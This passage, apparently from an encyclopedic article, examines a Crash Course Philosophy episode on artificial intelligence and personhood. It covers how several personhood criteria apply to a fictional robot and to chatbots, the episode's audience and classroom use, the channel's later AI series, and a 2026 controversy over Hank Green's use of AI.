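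Their argument is about machines that resemble humans emotionally as well as intellectually, so a machine that only thought might not qualify. Thinking could be enough on a broadly Kantian view, where the capacity to reason matters most, whereas a utilitarian view puts the most weight on pleasure and pain. Long notes that HAL, the spaceship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can think by any sensible definition but cares nothing for the pleasures its human captain looks forward to. If HAL cannot care about anything, a Kantian might still have qualms about switching it off, while a utilitarian would worry only about the effects on others.

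Green had already given viewers criteria for this step in the personhood episode. Video Highlight's summary lists five. John Noonan's genetic criterion requires human DNA. Warren's cognitive criterion has five parts: consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness. Under the social criterion, someone is a person if society recognises them as one or if anyone cares about them. Peter Singer's criterion is sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain. On the gradient theory, personhood comes in degrees. Green does not apply any of these criteria to Harry. The table shows how they would apply to Harry, as the episode describes him, and to a present-day chatbot.

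| Criterion | Harry | Present-day chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Not a person | Not a person |
| Cognitive | A person | Communicates and solves hard problems; the rest is in dispute |
| Social | A person, at least to his friends | A person to some users, but not to society at large |
| Sentience | A person, if his emotions are real feelings | Unknown |
| Gradient | Close to a full person | Depends on what the scale measures |

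The genetic criterion excludes both, but it would exclude Superman too. The two differ most in the cognitive and sentience rows, largely because Green simply told us that Harry has emotions. Without that assurance, Harry's entry under sentience would also be "unknown".

For the chatbot, consciousness is the main uncertainty. According to Schwitzgebel, a large majority of experts on consciousness agree that models like GPT-3 had none, but opinion about later systems is divided. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that conscious AI already existed. Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody knows, and that nobody will know before companies have built a great many systems whose consciousness is disputed.

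Self-motivated activity is another difficulty. Long quotes the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who thought the chatbot ELIZA's deeper problem was that it couldn't care, because it had no needs or goals of its own. Today's systems can work towards a goal for hours, but the goal usually comes from a user. Harry's taste for expensive gin, by contrast, seems to be his own.

The social criterion is the easiest for a chatbot to meet because it depends on how people feel about the chatbot. If being cared about is enough, users could make it a person by growing fond of it, and it would stop being one when they lost interest. The criterion would also deny personhood to a human being nobody cared about, which is a good reason to reject it.

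The gradient theory at least allows for a being that is partly a person, but it needs a scale for measuring personhood. A chatbot might be some way up a scale of cognitive ability but could be at zero on a scale of feeling. Copying raises a further problem, because a company can run many copies of the same chatbot. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that losing one recent copy among several would be less of a tragedy than the death of a unique being.

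### Moral and legal personhood

All five criteria are about moral standing, which is distinct from legal personhood. Companies have legal personhood without moral standing, while slave-owning societies denied legal rights to people who had the same moral standing as anyone else. Saudi Arabia's announcement in October 2017 that it had made a talking robot called Sophia a citizen did not show that the robot had a mind. Green's remark about people once labelled "non-persons" conflates legal and moral personhood, since those people were always persons even when they were not recognised as such.

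Much of the recent debate is about legal or social status. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting aside the question of consciousness. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons, and argues that societies can split up the bundle. For example, an AI system might be able to make contracts and face penalties for breaking them without gaining any other rights. The paper also warns that designers can exploit people's social instincts by making a product seem like a person.

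Pope Leo XIV, by contrast, told AI scientists on 30 October that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

Both positions concern who answers for the harm a machine does. If the law could penalise the machine itself, victims might have someone to pursue when no human is clearly at fault, but its makers might also find it easier to avoid blame. Leo's worry seems reasonable as long as the machine has nothing of its own to lose, because a penalty would then mean little unless a human also lost something.

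If Harry can suffer, his case is different. Cruelty to him would be wrong whatever the law said, and humans would also be responsible for him. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people would probably owe such a being more than they owe a human stranger, because they created it.

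## Audience, classroom use and place in AI education

The episode's audience is hard to estimate. YouTube shows a running view count for each video, but no published source seems to give a dated figure for this episode or for the whole philosophy series.

Crash Course's channel-wide figures are a poor measure of this episode's audience. The channel had more than 17 million subscribers and 2.2 billion views by March 2026, but it has more than fifty courses, and someone who subscribed for help with chemistry may never have watched a philosophy video. The channel was also smaller when the episode came out, and didn't reach 10 million subscribers until November 2019.

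Crash Course has made about 1,500 episodes, with an average of roughly 1.4 million views each, but this average is a poor guide to the audience for episode 23 because the views are unlikely to be evenly spread. The world history course was especially popular with American students preparing for the AP exam in that subject, and a new class of them arrives every year. Philosophy has no AP exam, which is a reason to expect a smaller audience for this episode. But people have become far more interested in AI since 2016, and some may have found the episode without looking at the rest of the course.

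Even an exact YouTube view count would not show how many people have watched the video. A teacher who shows it to thirty students may add one view, and a student who watches it three times may add three. Crash Course has also offered free downloads of its finished courses since June 2016, and watching a downloaded copy does not add to the YouTube count.

### Publishers, websites and lesson catalogues

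The Crash Course episode's best academic reference is in Oxford University Press's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence Web Links*, part of the student resources for the textbook *The World of Philosophy*. It is the first of four links that accompany Turing's 1950 paper. The others are the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on the Turing test by Graham Oppy and David Dowe, an episode of *Philosophy Talk* on artificial intelligence, and Robert Burton's *New York Times* essay "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love A.I."

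This is a good setting for the episode. Students who have just read Turing can notice that Green has changed the rules of Turing's game, and the encyclopedia article can help them with the details. They get less help with Searle and Lycan, since neither wrote any of the four linked items. Unless the course covers them elsewhere, students may know both men mainly through Green.

The technology news site Futurism featured the episode in a short item that ends with a question about what rights AI might need. The item is one of the few records of what a viewer took from the video. The writer describes the Turing test much as Green does, but leaves out Harry. The writer also says Green's sceptics think AI may never fully capture human thought because humans don't yet understand consciousness, but Searle doesn't argue this and Green doesn't say it.

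The writer then asks whether something that talks, walks, behaves and feels like a human is human, but Green asked whether it would be a person. Anyone who missed the personhood episode could easily make the same mistake.

Lesson Planet, a subscription catalogue of teaching materials, lists Crash Course as the video's publisher and recommends it for the last year of high school and for higher education. The catalogue's curators gave it five stars, but no teacher has rated it. The copy listed there lasts 8 minutes 31 seconds and has no advertising, so it is probably the original with the Squarespace messages removed. Its 31 search tags include "brother", "guys" and "motor oil" but not "Harry" or "Lycan", so a teacher searching the tags for material on Lycan would be unlikely to find the video.

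VoiceTube uses the Crash Course video to teach English. Learners can click on any word in the subtitles to look it up.

### Syllabuses and library guides

No public syllabus or library guide seems to assign this episode by name. Librarians and reviewers tend to recommend the whole series instead. El Paso Community College recommends it in its *Web Resources*. Internet Scout, a catalogue of educational websites, described the series when it had 43 episodes and highlighted the ones on Locke and Berkeley and on the good life.

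When only two episodes were out, a blogger recommended the series to teachers in Free Technology for Teachers' *A Crash Course on Philosophy*, mentioning "a fair amount of sarcasm". The blogger had found the series through Open Culture, where Jones suggested that viewers who wanted more take a free online philosophy course. Both wrote about six months before Green discussed Turing, so their recommendations don't cover this episode.

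Some university teachers of the philosophy of AI use other Crash Course videos. In *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, a syllabus for the University of Guam, Wurtz (2024) assigned two on Turing for the first class after the introduction, one from the computer science course and one from the history of science course, along with videos of people building computers inside the games *Minecraft* and *Magic: The Gathering*. Three weeks later, the class covered how a machine's symbols could come to mean anything, a question very close to Searle's worry about the Chinese room. For that class, Wurtz assigned a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad and videos of Harnad explaining the problem.

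In *Philosophy of AI* at the University of Washington, Moore (2023) listed the first episode of Crash Course's artificial intelligence series as optional viewing for the opening class and called the series "a gentle introduction". The required reading was two chapters of a book by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and an article by Jeffrey Dean of Google. Students had to read Turing's paper for the class two days later, but the optional items for that class did not include Green's account of it.

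Both teachers used Crash Course for background and original papers for philosophical argument, though two courses are too few to establish a pattern. That seems sensible in a course devoted to AI, where students have time to read Turing. Green's episode may be more useful in a general introduction to philosophy that has only one class for the subject.

One ethics instructor's public collection of videos for a class leaves out episode 23, although ethics teachers might seem the more likely audience because much of the script is about who counts as a person. The collection includes thirteen other episodes of the philosophy series, among them number 21, on personhood, and the episode on non-human animals.

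### What viewers might learn

No known study has measured what people learn from this episode. Its place in a textbook's list of links and its five stars from Lesson Planet both show that someone thought it useful, but not whether students understood the Chinese room any better after watching it.

A teacher who bases a quiz on the episode's script could mark a wrong answer as correct. If asked whether Searle thought a machine could ever think, a student who remembers the episode perfectly would probably say no, but Searle's answer was yes. To catch this error, the teacher would have to draw the questions from the original texts.

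A better experiment would randomly assign students to watch the episode, read a few pages of Turing and Searle, or do both. A few weeks later, researchers could give all the students an unfamiliar case, such as a chatbot that passes for human in a text conversation, and ask whether this shows that it understands anything. They would also need to record who had seen the personhood episode, since that would affect answers about Harry's moral standing.

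The script's speed may be an obstacle. In the Crash Course transcript, Green deals with the objections about souls, children and blood in seven sentences, though philosophers have written whole papers on narrower points. Someone watching alone can pause or rewind, but must first notice that a point needs more thought.

When Green describes the Turing test, he asks four questions in a row without pausing for answers: whether you could tell which player was human, how you would tell, what you would ask and what answers you would expect. A teacher could stop the video there and have the class discuss the questions for twenty minutes. Students can now also try their ideas on a real chatbot, which was much harder to do in 2016.

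### Crash Course's later series on AI

Crash Course came back to AI several times, mostly with different questions.

| Series | Dates | Episodes | Presenter | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Philosophy*, number 23 | August 2016 | 1 of 46 | Hank Green | Could a machine think, and could it be a person? |
| *Computer Science* | February to December 2017 | 40 | Carrie Anne Philbin | How do computers work? |
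| *Artificial Intelligence* | August to December 2019 | 20 | Jabril Ashe | How do AI systems work, and how can viewers make one? |
| *Futures of AI* | November to December 2025 | 5 | Kousha Navidar | Where might AI lead? |

The 2017 course devoted episode 15 to Turing as part of its account of computing. Green also returned to him in "The Computer and Turing", an episode of the history of science course, which began in 2018. Both episodes present Turing as a founder of computer science, whereas the philosophy episode covers his view of thinking.

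The 2019 series is much more practical. Ashe explains the main ways machines learn and devotes five episodes to building one program each, which read handwriting, imitate a YouTuber, play a video game, recommend films and tell cats from dogs. AI4K12, an initiative for teaching AI in American schools, lists the series among its resources, and public broadcasters such as South Carolina ETV carry it. The series has a much clearer place in AI education than Green's episode, probably because a teacher can use it to show students how the technology works.

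None of its twenty titles mentions persons, minds or consciousness. Episode 18, on algorithmic bias, comes closest to moral philosophy. In it, Ashe describes five common ways a system can treat people unfairly, whereas Green had asked what obligations people might have to machines.

John Green Bot gave the series an obvious chance to ask Green's question again, but the series uses the robot as a comic partner and a pupil. According to the episode descriptions on South Carolina ETV's website, Ashe and the robot have regular movie nights, and Ashe builds the film recommender to save those nights. The robot therefore has a friend and opinions about films, which is a reasonable start on a list like Harry's.

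The last episode uses the term "Artificial General Intelligence" instead of "strong AI". In the blurb on WQED's *Crash Course* page, the makers say they have spent much of the series explaining why Artificial General Intelligence, as seen in films, does not exist. The term usually means a system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. This definition concerns only ability, so it avoids the confusion in Green's version of strong AI, but it also leaves out Searle's question about understanding. One of the blurb's examples of AI falling short is Siri, which Green had used as an example of weak AI three years earlier.

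*Futures of AI* appeared when chatbots were already part of ordinary life, and it ran for only five episodes. Its title suggests that it covers the consequences of AI, but the published listings don't make clear whether Navidar discusses personhood. Crash Course's earlier courses on computer science and artificial intelligence weren't built around personhood, so Green's episode remains the channel's main treatment of it.

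The YouTube description of episode 23 now links to Crash Course's 2019 AI series with the words "Curious about AI?" The description has no correction about Searle and no reading list, so viewers who want to check what Green says have to find the texts themselves.

### Corrections and trust

The channel has withdrawn work it thought was bad. In October 2016, less than three months after episode 23, it took down the first episodes of a human geography course about two weeks after announcing the series. John Green blamed factual mistakes and "too strident a tone", and said the team had rushed because it was short of staff and money. The philosophy episode's mistake about Searle is smaller, and few viewers would notice it without reading the paper.

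*YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* (Pearl, 2026) reports that viewers began to question how Green prepared his videos in the summer of 2026, after he said "I appreciate the pushback" in one of them, a phrase that many people associate with chatbots. Green denied reading out AI-written text but admitted using notes from a language model, and later wrote on Reddit that his use of such systems was "not healthy for me or good for the world". Some fans supported him, while one called the affair "disgusting" and thought it would set science communication back years. Green promised fewer videos on his personal channel and paused work on two puzzle games. Randolph, in *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*, quotes Joe Hanson, who presents a science programme for PBS, as saying that an audience's trust "is our currency". Neither journalist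 reports that AI affected any Crash Course script, and it can't have affected this one, which Tallman wrote more than six years before ChatGPT existed. The dispute matters for teaching of this kind because viewers of a ten-minute video with no reading list rely on the presenter and writers to have understood the sources. It was also an informal Turing test, in which people suspected a machine of writing a sentence that, by Green's account, was his own.
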